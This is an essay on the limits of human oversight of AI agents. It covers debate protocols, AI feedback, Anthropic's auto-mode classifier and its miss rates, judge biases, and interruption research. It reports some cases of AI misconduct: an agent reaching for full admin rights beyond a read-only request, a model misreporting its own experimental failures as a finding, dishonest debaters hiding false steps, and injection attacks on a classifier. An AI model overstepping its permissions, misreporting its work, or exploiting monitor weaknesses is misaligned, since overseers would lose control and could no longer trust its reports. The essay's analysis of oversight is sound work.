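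The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and picks out useful quotations. It then reasons about each claim and rates both the claims and the whole sentence. Given the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in Europe", it would check the date and the record separately.

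Splitting a judgement into parts relieves working memory, as it did for the payments specialist, and increases throughput because several people can work at once. But it works only if people can judge the parts separately. Two people reviewing the agent's change to the payment code could each have answered their own question correctly and still reached the wrong verdict together.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this objection for one of the hardest cases, deciding from a large body of AI-written research whether the next AI system is safe. They accept that better training for judges and clearer interfaces would improve human feedback, but doubt that this would be enough. They also see two problems with splitting the question into parts. Some parts still require judgement, such as deciding how much a particular experiment reveals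 about the new system, and experts may disagree about these judgements. They still think splitting is worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question whether safety research meets this condition.

The other problem is putting the parts back together. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if the errors all come from one shared assumption. A person who reads only one of the studies can't tell that the other nine depend on the same assumption.

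Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method of scalable oversight deals with this problem satisfactorily, and they offer two ideas. Researchers could draw a network of how their pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers sometimes do when assessing dangerous equipment. Or an AI system could condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. A separate AI system would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much they had preserved. Reviewers would then have fewer connections to track, but they would rely on an AI system to choose what they see.

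### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Developers train both systems on the verdicts, and because human time is expensive, a reward model can replace the judge in most debates. After training, the user asks a question and gets an answer without a debate.

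Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Debate is meant mainly for questions beyond the judge's expertise. It could also help with counterfactual reasoning, since each debater gains by describing a better alternative that the other ignored. It could help with bias too, since a debater can warn the judge about a misleading argument.

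Suppose a town wants to reopen a footbridge and has a 600-page inspection report. The official in charge is not an engineer and has ten minutes to find out whether every cable passed its safety test. Two AI systems have read the report. The first says that every cable passed. The second objects that the south cables failed in March. The first agrees, but says that the contractor replaced them and the new ones passed in June. The second agrees that they were replaced, but says that the June test covered only the north side. The first insists that it covered both.

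The two systems now disagree about a single fact. The second system cites a sentence on page 412, which says that high winds limited the June test to the north cables. The official finds the sentence on that page of the town's own copy and rules for the second system.

That sentence alone doesn't prove that the south cables went untested, because somebody might have tested them in July. But if the report recorded a July test, the first system could have won by quoting it. It based its case on June instead, which the official takes as evidence that no better reply exists. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, since a first system that overlooked the July test would lose a debate it should have won. The official also needs a way to check that quotations are genuine. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, has a similar set-up, in which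 judges have limited access to a text and the debaters quote evidence from it.

A debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument. In the strict version Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who switches answers loses, even if the new answer is better. They assume that well-trained debaters would have opened with their best answer.

A dispute about a total takes a further step to settle. Suppose the report lists 4,096 bolts, and the first system says that 31 are defective. If the second disputes this, the first has to give a count for each half of the list, say 12 and 19. If 31 is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, because they add up to 31. The second system picks the half it disputes, the first splits that half again, and after 12 rounds a single bolt is left for the official to look up. A list of a million bolts would take 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues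 use this procedure to settle how many primes there are below a very large number.

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with classes of problems in computer science. A judge who can only check a finished solution can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, a judge with no more computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues call this comparison an analogy. Real debaters are not perfect, and people do not judge as consistently as an algorithm.

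### When nobody can find the lie

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plausible when the judge can check the end of the argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical study of debate, gives the example of solving equations, where the judge can easily tell who is right, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. This is not guaranteed when the question is which of two immigration policies does more good.

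The main theoretical objection is that a dishonest debater could defend a false conclusion with an argument of, say, a hundred technical steps, built so that neither side can tell which one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to challenge a particular step, and almost any step it picks will be sound. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose in practice when OpenAI held debates between people.

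The newest reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the rules of debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, only has to estimate how probable each step is. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw to cast doubt on the conclusion. In the example, it can give each of the hundred steps a probability of 99%, and the prover cannot show that any of these figures is unreasonable, because it can't locate the false step either. If the steps are independent, the conclusion is then only 37% likely (0.99^100).

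But an honest argument of the same shape may also fail. If each step really has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion is 90% likely, but few judges could say whether a step deserves 99.9% or 99%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences. Software tests can support a stable argument. Five independent tests that each have a 70% chance of catching a certain bug will all miss it about once in 400 cases. If the true chance is 60%, they will all miss it about once in 100, which is still rare.

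Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. When the only available arguments are unstable, the method rejects true claims along with false ones, which they consider the safer mistake. They have since corrected an error in their first version's definition of stability. We can learn little from a proof of this kind about how people would cope with estimating probabilities, and AISI lists a trial with human participants among the experiments it wants researchers to run.

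Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal, this repair, and the paper in which Bowkis and colleagues doubt whether either can handle correlated evidence. Many of the most serious objections to debate thus come from people who want it to work.

### When the judge is the weak point

Even excellent debaters cannot help a judge who will not listen. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, using several of them, and giving more weight to the better ones. They also consider a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time, which is close to the limits of working memory. In theory that is enough, just as a beginner at Go can check that each move is legal and count the final score. They concede that people might make more mistakes when judging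 this way.

Judges can also misunderstand the question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI between two computer science experts, in which the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding what the debate was about. The honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding, so could not correct it. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar.

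A dishonest debater may create confusion by using a word in one sense early on and in another later. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes how a debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, with the judge seeing the answers. In the bridge debate, the second system could ask the earlier copy of the first whether "passed" means passed under a full load. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot choose the meaning that turned out to be convenient.

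Mistakes that all judges share need a different remedy. An AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small share of the human answers, say 1%. A claim then succeeds only if its supporting argument would still hold if that many human answers were wrong, whichever ones they were.

One reader objected that this gives the attacker too much power, since 1% of a million possible questions is 10,000, which could easily include every answer that matters to one particular claim. The post itself also raises the possibility that 1% is too low, because trained debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions on which people are wrong far more often. A reply below the post suggests raising the percentage until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little, with the caveat that this "isn't amazing".

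Irving and Askell would stop AI systems from pretending to have answers on subjects that people judge badly whatever help they get. To identify these subjects, experimenters need to test judges on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges do not.

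## The case for leaving routine checks to machines

Critiques and debates still end with a person giving a verdict. The third answer to the limits of human supervision leaves most verdicts to machines. Its supporters argue that attention is scarce and that people waste it on repetitive checks. Someone who has approved 199 harmless commands in an afternoon is unlikely to read the next one with care, while a program applies the same test to every command. Machines should therefore make the routine checks, and people should set the rules and decide the few matters they judge well.

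Machine checks would also fill a gap in the case for redesign. Letting an agent take 190 of its 200 steps without asking works only if someone can tell which ten it should ask about, and a machine that examines every step could identify those ten while the agent works. Developers have applied the same idea to training, where a model can compare thousands of answers that raters would otherwise have to read.

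### Written principles in place of ratings

AI feedback means that a model, rather than a person, judges which of two answers is better. Anthropic published an early and influential version, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels identifying which answers were harmful. People supplied a few worked examples and a "constitution" of about ten principles in ordinary language.

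"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" was partly an attempt to fix a fault that human raters had caused. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier assistant for evasive answers, so it often refused controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model repeatedly criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and they trained a new model on the final versions. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices instead of human ratings of harmlessness,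 but they still used human ratings of helpfulness.

Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harmfulness, but the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new assistant. Better instructions for the original raters might have fixed part of the problem too.

Bai and colleagues also valued the short list because people can read it, whereas nobody can look through tens of thousands of ratings and say what they add up to. But they warned that handing more of the judging to AI could obscure how a system reaches its decisions.

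AI feedback has since become a standard tool. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, human feedback became a bottleneck as models grew, and AI judges took over some of the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still calls human evaluation the gold standard, but reports that many benchmarks now rely partly or fully on language models as judges because people are expensive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that AI feedback could also work on tasks too hard for people to rate.

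Training models on AI feedback instead of human feedback has had good but uneven results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a study in which people had no significant preference between summaries from models trained on either kind of feedback, and rated the model trained on AI feedback as more harmless. Other researchers found that AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct, and proposed combining it with human feedback.

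### Random errors and systematic ones

Human and machine errors behave differently as ratings accumulate. In the simple model that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, a human rating of an answer x is

R_human(x) = R*(x) + ε

where R*(x) is the answer's true quality and ε is a random error that is zero on average. A machine judge's rating is R*(x) + δ(x), where δ(x) is an error that depends on the answer itself. Averaging N human ratings divides the typical error by √N. If single ratings are typically off by 2 points, the average of 400 is off by about 0.1. But if a machine judge gives every confident-sounding answer half a point too much, it will still do so after a million ratings.

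The model treats human error as random noise, but human ratings also contain a systematic error, a δ of their own. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasion did not make random errors, and neither did the 60 raters in the earlier example who all missed the same false statement. A machine's δ is at least easier to study, because a researcher can, with little effort, run the same judge on the same answer with one feature changed.

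### A classifier in place of approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, until the company offered a replacement called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode works.

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project also go ahead at once, and the user can review and undo them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action before it happens. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons step by step about whatever the first pass flagged.

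The classifier works from written rules. More than twenty rules describe actions to block, such as permanently destroying data, sending internal data outside or switching off logging. A short list of exceptions covers harmless cases. Users can add rules and name the servers and services they trust. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted.

The classifier also has to establish what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), the agent might delete the copies on a shared server as well as those on the user's own machine. The request doesn't clearly cover the shared copies, so the classifier should block their deletion. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision.

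In one case inside the company, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier compared the request with the command and caught the mismatch. A tired person could easily miss it, because both the request and the command concern access to the same account.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier should never permit some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

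When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the second pass also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second pass could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

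### Why auto mode became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two main reasons: users approved nearly every request, and in a study with 1,053 paid testers the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

Many users had also stopped checking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. This is probably the best practical argument for auto mode, since these users would otherwise have no checks.

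Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the study with testers because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

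In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra* mentions a protection called auto-review, which the company normally provides to users of its coding agent Codex and of ChatGPT Work.

### What people would still do

Under this arrangement, people write the principles and set the boundaries, such as which servers an agent may touch. They also review the agent's plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. People also decide what to do when the classifier keeps blocking the agent, and they review high-stakes work themselves, as Anthropic still recommends for important changes to production infrastructure.

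Tests by the research institute Epoch AI support roughly this division of labour. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from the institute's own work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, one model set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing.

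People also have to check the classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier allows 10,000 actions in a month and a reviewer examines 300 of them, chosen at random. If all 300 are sound, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the allowed actions were bad (0.99^300 is about 0.05). At two minutes per action, reviewing the sample takes ten hours, while reviewing the full set would take more than 330. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would require a sample of about 3,000. Sampling therefore detects common mistakes quickly but is poor at detecting rare ones, and it requires a reviewer who can recognise a bad action on sight.

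### People with the same limits write the rules

A written rule can be as mistaken as a rating, and a mistake in a rule affects every case it covers. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should revise them. Intentions are also hard to put into words.

Supporters can reply that rule-writers work under better conditions than raters or approvers, because they can take a week over a sentence, test it on old cases and publish it for criticism. A rater has to be right thousands of times, usually alone and in a hurry. This is a good reply as long as somebody revisits the rules. Most users will probably keep whatever rules the company ships, so a lot depends on the few people who write them.

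### Machine judges have biases of their own

Language models tend to favour their own output. When they screen job applications, for example, they prefer résumés they wrote to equally good ones written by people. A developer who used such a model to grade answers would be training the next model to resemble the judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is what one would expect from training against a biased judge.

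*Self-attribution bias* reports a related bias in models asked to rate code changes and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models were more lenient when an action appeared earlier in the same conversation as their own turn than when they saw the same action fresh. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Occasionally a model rated an action's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action fresh, but 0 when the action appeared as its own.

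Ordinary tests can miss an AI judge's weakness at checking its own work. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one judge scored 0.99 at telling good code changes from bad ones when another source had written them, but 0.89 when it had written them itself. A developer who tested it only on stored examples from other sources would have overestimated how well it could check its own code.

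A fairly simple remedy is to show the action to the judge in a new conversation. Auto mode's classifier already works outside the agent's conversation and does not see the agent's messages, so it should avoid most of this problem. A new conversation may do less to reduce a model's general preference for its own writing, which could come from favoring a certain style.

### Shared mistakes

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose an agent takes a harmful step once in 100 tasks and the checker misses 10% of harmful steps. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, one task in 1,000 ends badly. If both models tend to fail in the same situations, so that the checker misses 90% of harmful steps, nine in 1,000 do, compared with ten if there were no checker.

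Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such overlap. AI systems often share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods, and systems trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that people notice, so a human audit may miss the same errors as the machine check. Anthropic's classifier, as the company first described it, was a Claude model checking the work of Claude models.

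Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that do safety research, where a mistake could stay hidden until after a dangerous system is in use. Mistakes missed by routine checks are easier to find and correct. When an agent deletes the wrong database, someone usually notices, and the developer can add the case to the tests. The objection is stronger for AI feedback in training, because a slightly wrong standard for good answers causes no visible accident. Using a checker from another developer would probably reduce the overlap, though human reviewers share biases too.

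### The seller's evidence

Most of the figures in favour of auto mode come from Anthropic, which sells it and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. Anthropic did pay outsiders to test the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and after improvements the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. However, Anthropic reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so that test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

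Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

In Anthropic's defence, it published the 17% miss rate itself and explained what the figure means for different users. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned all checks off, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

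## Do interruptions and parallel work make expert judgement worse or only slower?

A developer who reviews one agent's code while two other agents work will probably have to stop several times to answer their questions. If these interruptions only slow the developer down, tools that make switching easier would let one person supervise more agents. But if interruptions also make the developer's judgement worse, one person can't supervise many agents well, even with time to spare.

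The three positions differ on how to handle interruptions. Supporters of redesign would limit interruptions and the number of agents per person. Those who favour AI help could have an assistant summarise what the supervisor missed, which should be enough if interruptions only slow the supervisor down. If they also make verdicts worse, the case for machine checks would be stronger, because a classifier that settles 190 of an agent's 200 requests spares the supervisor 190 interruptions.

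### How people find their way back to a task

Much of the research on interruptions draws on Altmann and Trafton's (2002) memory-for-goals theory. A goal can be as small as "check whether the lock can run out". Each goal in memory has a level of activation, which rises when the person thinks about the goal and falls when they stop. The person acts on whichever goal is most active at the time.

An interruption brings in a new goal, and the old one starts to fade. To go back to work, the person has to retrieve the old goal from among others that are still fairly active, including completed ones. Cues such as a cursor left mid-line or a half-written note make this easier. Altmann and Trafton tested this theory with a computer simulation of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must keep setting one goal aside to pursue another.

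Psychologists measure the time retrieval takes as the resumption lag, which runs from the end of an interruption to the first step back on the original task. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving a similar puzzle and had them fill in mood checklists. People took longer to make their next move after an 18-second interruption than after a six-second one, and knowing the length in advance didn't help. More complex interruptions also led to longer lags. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports the same two effects in people programming a video recorder, with interruptions of up to a minute.

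Older experiments seemed to contradict the theory. In 1989 Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game for 30 seconds, and in another experiment for nearly three minutes, and neither interruption made people play worse. Monk and colleagues suggest that Gillie and Broadbent's measure, overall performance, can hide a delay of a second or two when people return to the game. They also suggest that memory for goals fades quickly at first and then more slowly, so most of the loss may already have happened after 30 seconds. If that is right, a supervisor who stops to answer an agent's quick question may lose almost as much as one who stops for three minutes.

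The effect of an interruption also depends on what it requires the person to do. Someone waiting for a reply can glance back at the original task and keep its goal in mind, which isn't possible while writing a long answer. An agent that asks for a yes or no should therefore disrupt its supervisor's original task less than one that asks for a choice between two designs.

A resumption lag is harmless as long as the person returns to the right place. But according to the theory, the person will carry on with the wrong goal if it is the most active, and may not notice.

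### Losing one's place in three seconds

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, designed a task to produce this kind of mistake. Three hundred undergraduates repeatedly went through seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. Each letter stood for a simple judgement about characters on a screen, such as whether a character was underlined or in italics for U. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so participants had to remember. Every six steps or so, they had to stop and copy a few characters into a box. Copying four characters took an average of 4.4 seconds, and copying two took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step.

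Right after the longer interruptions, participants went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Right after the shorter ones, the rate was 4.3%, compared with 2.0%. The effect was limited to the first step after the interruption. Interruptions did not increase mistakes in the judgements themselves, such as calling a red character yellow.

They also hardly hesitated when resuming. The first step took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after a longer interruption, and there was no measurable delay after a shorter one. A supervisor who resumes at the wrong point may therefore get no warning of the mistake.

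Most earlier studies had found the opposite, long delays and no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues point out that many of those studies used screens with more information, so participants could take the time to work out where they had been. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for people who supervise AI. The same interruption may slow people down when the work shows where they stopped, and make them less accurate when it doesn't.

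Two details make the result less alarming. After a longer interruption, people most often repeated the step they had just completed, while people working without a break were more likely to skip one. Repeating a check takes a reviewer an extra minute, which is less serious than skipping one and possibly missing a fault. The added risk from any single interruption is also small, since an increase of four percentage points means that people lose their place one extra time in every 25 interruptions.

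The payment code from earlier shows how losing one's place could matter. Suppose the reviewer has established that the bank's confirmation can get lost and that two workers share the queue. As the reviewer turns to the lock, another agent asks for permission to install a package. The reviewer answers, returns to the same screen of code, and goes on to the request number, believing the lock is already checked. The verdict can then be wrong even if every later judgement is correct, because the reviewer never finished checking the lock.

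However, undergraduates who sort coloured letters are very different from experts with years of practice. The best evidence on interrupted experts comes from hospitals, and it conflicts.

### Evidence from interrupted doctors

Researchers at a teaching hospital in Sydney shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours in 2014 and recorded every interruption, an average of 7.9 an hour. A pharmacist who had not seen these records then checked 239 medication orders that 28 of the physicians had written. The orders contained 208 errors. Most were procedural, such as a missing unit, but 27 were clinical, such as a drug unsuited to the patient's disease.

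When the physicians were interrupted while prescribing, their rate of clinical errors was 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5), but their rate of procedural errors barely changed. When they did two things at once, they made 1.9 times as many procedural errors, with no clear effect on clinical ones. Physicians who had slept less than usual made clinical errors at 16 times the normal rate (4.8 to 56). Better working memory seemed to protect against errors, as an extra 10 points on a 75-point test was associated with 19% fewer of them.

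The figures for interruptions fit the UNRAVEL experiment fairly well. Choosing the right drug requires memory of the patient, while writing a unit correctly does not, and only the choice of drug got worse with interruptions. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that choosing the drug is the most complex part of prescribing and writing abbreviations is nearly automatic.

However, 27 errors are too few to estimate any of these ratios precisely, and the interval for sleep is very wide. The study was also observational, so an interruption and an error may have a common cause. For example, a patient who is getting worse may lead a nurse to interrupt the physician and may also be hard to prescribe for. The researchers accounted for how busy the department was, but that doesn't capture how difficult each patient was. Most of the errors (94%) were of minor or no importance.

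Experiments can rule out common causes of this kind. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which residents (doctors in specialist training) in Saudi Arabia diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Some worked without a break, while others had to stop partway through a case. The interruptions were word puzzles in the first experiment and, in the later two, requests of the sort doctors get on a ward, such as an intern asking whether a patient's vomiting made a diagnosis less likely. The third experiment added time pressure, with a display that showed all participants as falling behind, whatever their actual speed.

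| Experiment | Interruption | Accuracy with and without interruption | Seconds per case with and without interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (42 residents) | Puzzles, after which the full case reappeared | 0.88 and 0.91 out of 2 | 388 and 319 |
| 2 (78 residents) | Ward requests, with no way back to the patient's history | 0.95 and 0.94 out of 2 | 699 and 505 |
| 3 (30 residents) | The same requests under time pressure | 0.42 and 0.37 out of 1 | 98 and 82 |

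Interruptions did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the experiments. Interrupted residents were slower each time, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment, and part of it may be the time they spent writing replies. Alajaji and colleagues cite one earlier experiment on diagnosis, by Monteiro and colleagues, in which interruptions also slowed the work without reducing accuracy.

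The samples were small enough that the experiments could have missed a modest loss. Judging by the published averages and spreads, interruptions could have lowered scores by about a quarter in the first experiment and about a sixth in the second. The third is the most informative because the fall could have been only about 7%, but its participants got fewer than half of the cases even partly right.

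### Why the studies might disagree

The residents could look at the case again only in the first experiment. In the other two, the software did not let them return to the patient's history and their accuracy still did not fall, so rereading the case does not explain the result there.

The timing of those interruptions may have helped. Each one came after the history and before the test results, at a natural break between two pages. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that residents had already formed a preliminary diagnosis by then. A diagnosis such as "probably an overactive thyroid" is a single chunk, which is much easier to remember through an interruption than a half-finished list of checks. The test results would then have acted as a cue. In the Sydney emergency department, by contrast, colleagues could interrupt physicians in the middle of an order.

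The tasks also differ. Diagnosis from a written case is largely pattern recognition, while safe prescribing requires separate checks, for example of the dose and the patient's other conditions. An order looks the same whether or not one of those checks was missed. The Sydney researchers cite a simulation in which every anaesthetist who dealt with an interruption at once went on to give the patient a blood product without checking it, which seems to be a skipped step rather than poor judgement.

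It is also possible that interruptions do no harm in either setting and that difficult patients explain the Sydney result. Or interruptions may do harm that the experiments missed. As Alajaji and colleagues acknowledge, reading an interruption on a computer screen involves little of the stress of a real ward, and the participants in the second experiment were in the middle of exams and may have tried unusually hard.

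Other hospital research is too limited to settle the question. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies, only one of which directly examined errors in a task. They conclude that nobody has established a causal link between distraction and harm to patients in emergency departments. *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, an observational study, found more errors and near errors when there were more interruptions, but the nurses corrected 68% of their errors themselves, so the lasting effect of those errors was lost time.

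Approval requests differ slightly from other interruptions because the interruption itself requires a judgement. The closest study is *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, in which emergency physicians listened to a medical student describe a patient and had to break off to read heart traces for signs of a dangerous type of heart attack. Switching between the tasks was not associated with how accurately they read the traces.

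This is reassuring for requests that contain everything the supervisor needs, as a heart trace more or less does. But many requests from agents leave out information the supervisor has to remember or look up. For example, whether it is safe for an agent to delete a folder can depend on what the agent copied there an hour ago.

Interruptions probably do the most damage when a judgement depends on intermediate results that the person is keeping in their head. Someone comparing two short answers on one screen should be fairly safe. The risk is much higher for someone tracing a fault through several files without notes.

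### Watching several agents at once

People who run several agents create many of their own interruptions. Long, Shi and colleagues (*ParallelPilot*, 2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. They often started a second agent to avoid waiting idly for the first. All 14 complained of the effort of coordinating and watching the agents. They found agents that had been waiting unnoticed for an answer, and one developer "couldn't even remember" what they had told an agent in another window.

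Supervisors cannot solve this problem by reading everything their agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about five. A single agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents working at once write roughly 20 to 27 times as fast.

The Boston Consulting Group survey that Hallsworth cites suggests that such work is tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed, who worked at large US companies, said they had experienced "brain fry". People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that workers with brain fry made 39%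 more major errors and 11% more minor ones.

These figures are self-reported, and nobody checked the respondents' work. The question also suggested the cause. According to Axios, it asked whether people had ever felt mentally tired from using or overseeing AI tools more than they could cope with, so anyone who answered yes was also giving an opinion about why they were tired. People who feel exhausted may remember their mistakes more vividly, or people in difficult jobs may both tire sooner and make more mistakes. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the fall in productivity at four or more tools as self-reported too. Using four different tools is also not the same as using four agents in one program. The survey is decent evidence that many people find this work draining, but it is poor evidence about the quality of their judgement.

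Long and colleagues measured performance directly. They built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, for people who run several agents. Before work starts, it identifies tasks that depend on one another or would change the same file. While the agents work, it keeps a log and short summaries of each session. Its dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need an answer.

Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on a small project with the tool and up to 20 minutes on a similar project without it, in varying order. Each project had six small programming tasks. With the tool, developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and finished an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19. At their busiest, they ran 3.25 agents instead of 2.31. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed their attention rose from 3.6 to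 6.2, and their rating of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.5 to 2.7.

Participants' sense of control rose only slightly, from 3.94 to 4.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So could the smaller rise in how successfully they felt they had redirected an agent. When asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

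With 16 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement in control. But the participants' comments suggest another reason for the result, which is that a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the developer has to look at the code to decide whether the agent is taking the right approach. Some participants also saw a drawback in letting the tool do the tracking. Two said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. Another described relying on the tool as "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth admitted to "not thinking as hard".

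ParallelPilot is good evidence that better tools reduce the time lost to parallel work, but the trial did not test whether people judged the work better or worse. Participants did not have to review code, and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a change to the program. Most participants were also fairly new to running agents in parallel, and they worked for the company whose researchers had built the tool.

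### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots estimate how many of them one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Applied to agents, the formula is

agents per person = (time an agent runs alone + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. Each cycle takes 15 minutes, which is enough time for five three-minute visits, so one supervisor can handle five agents.

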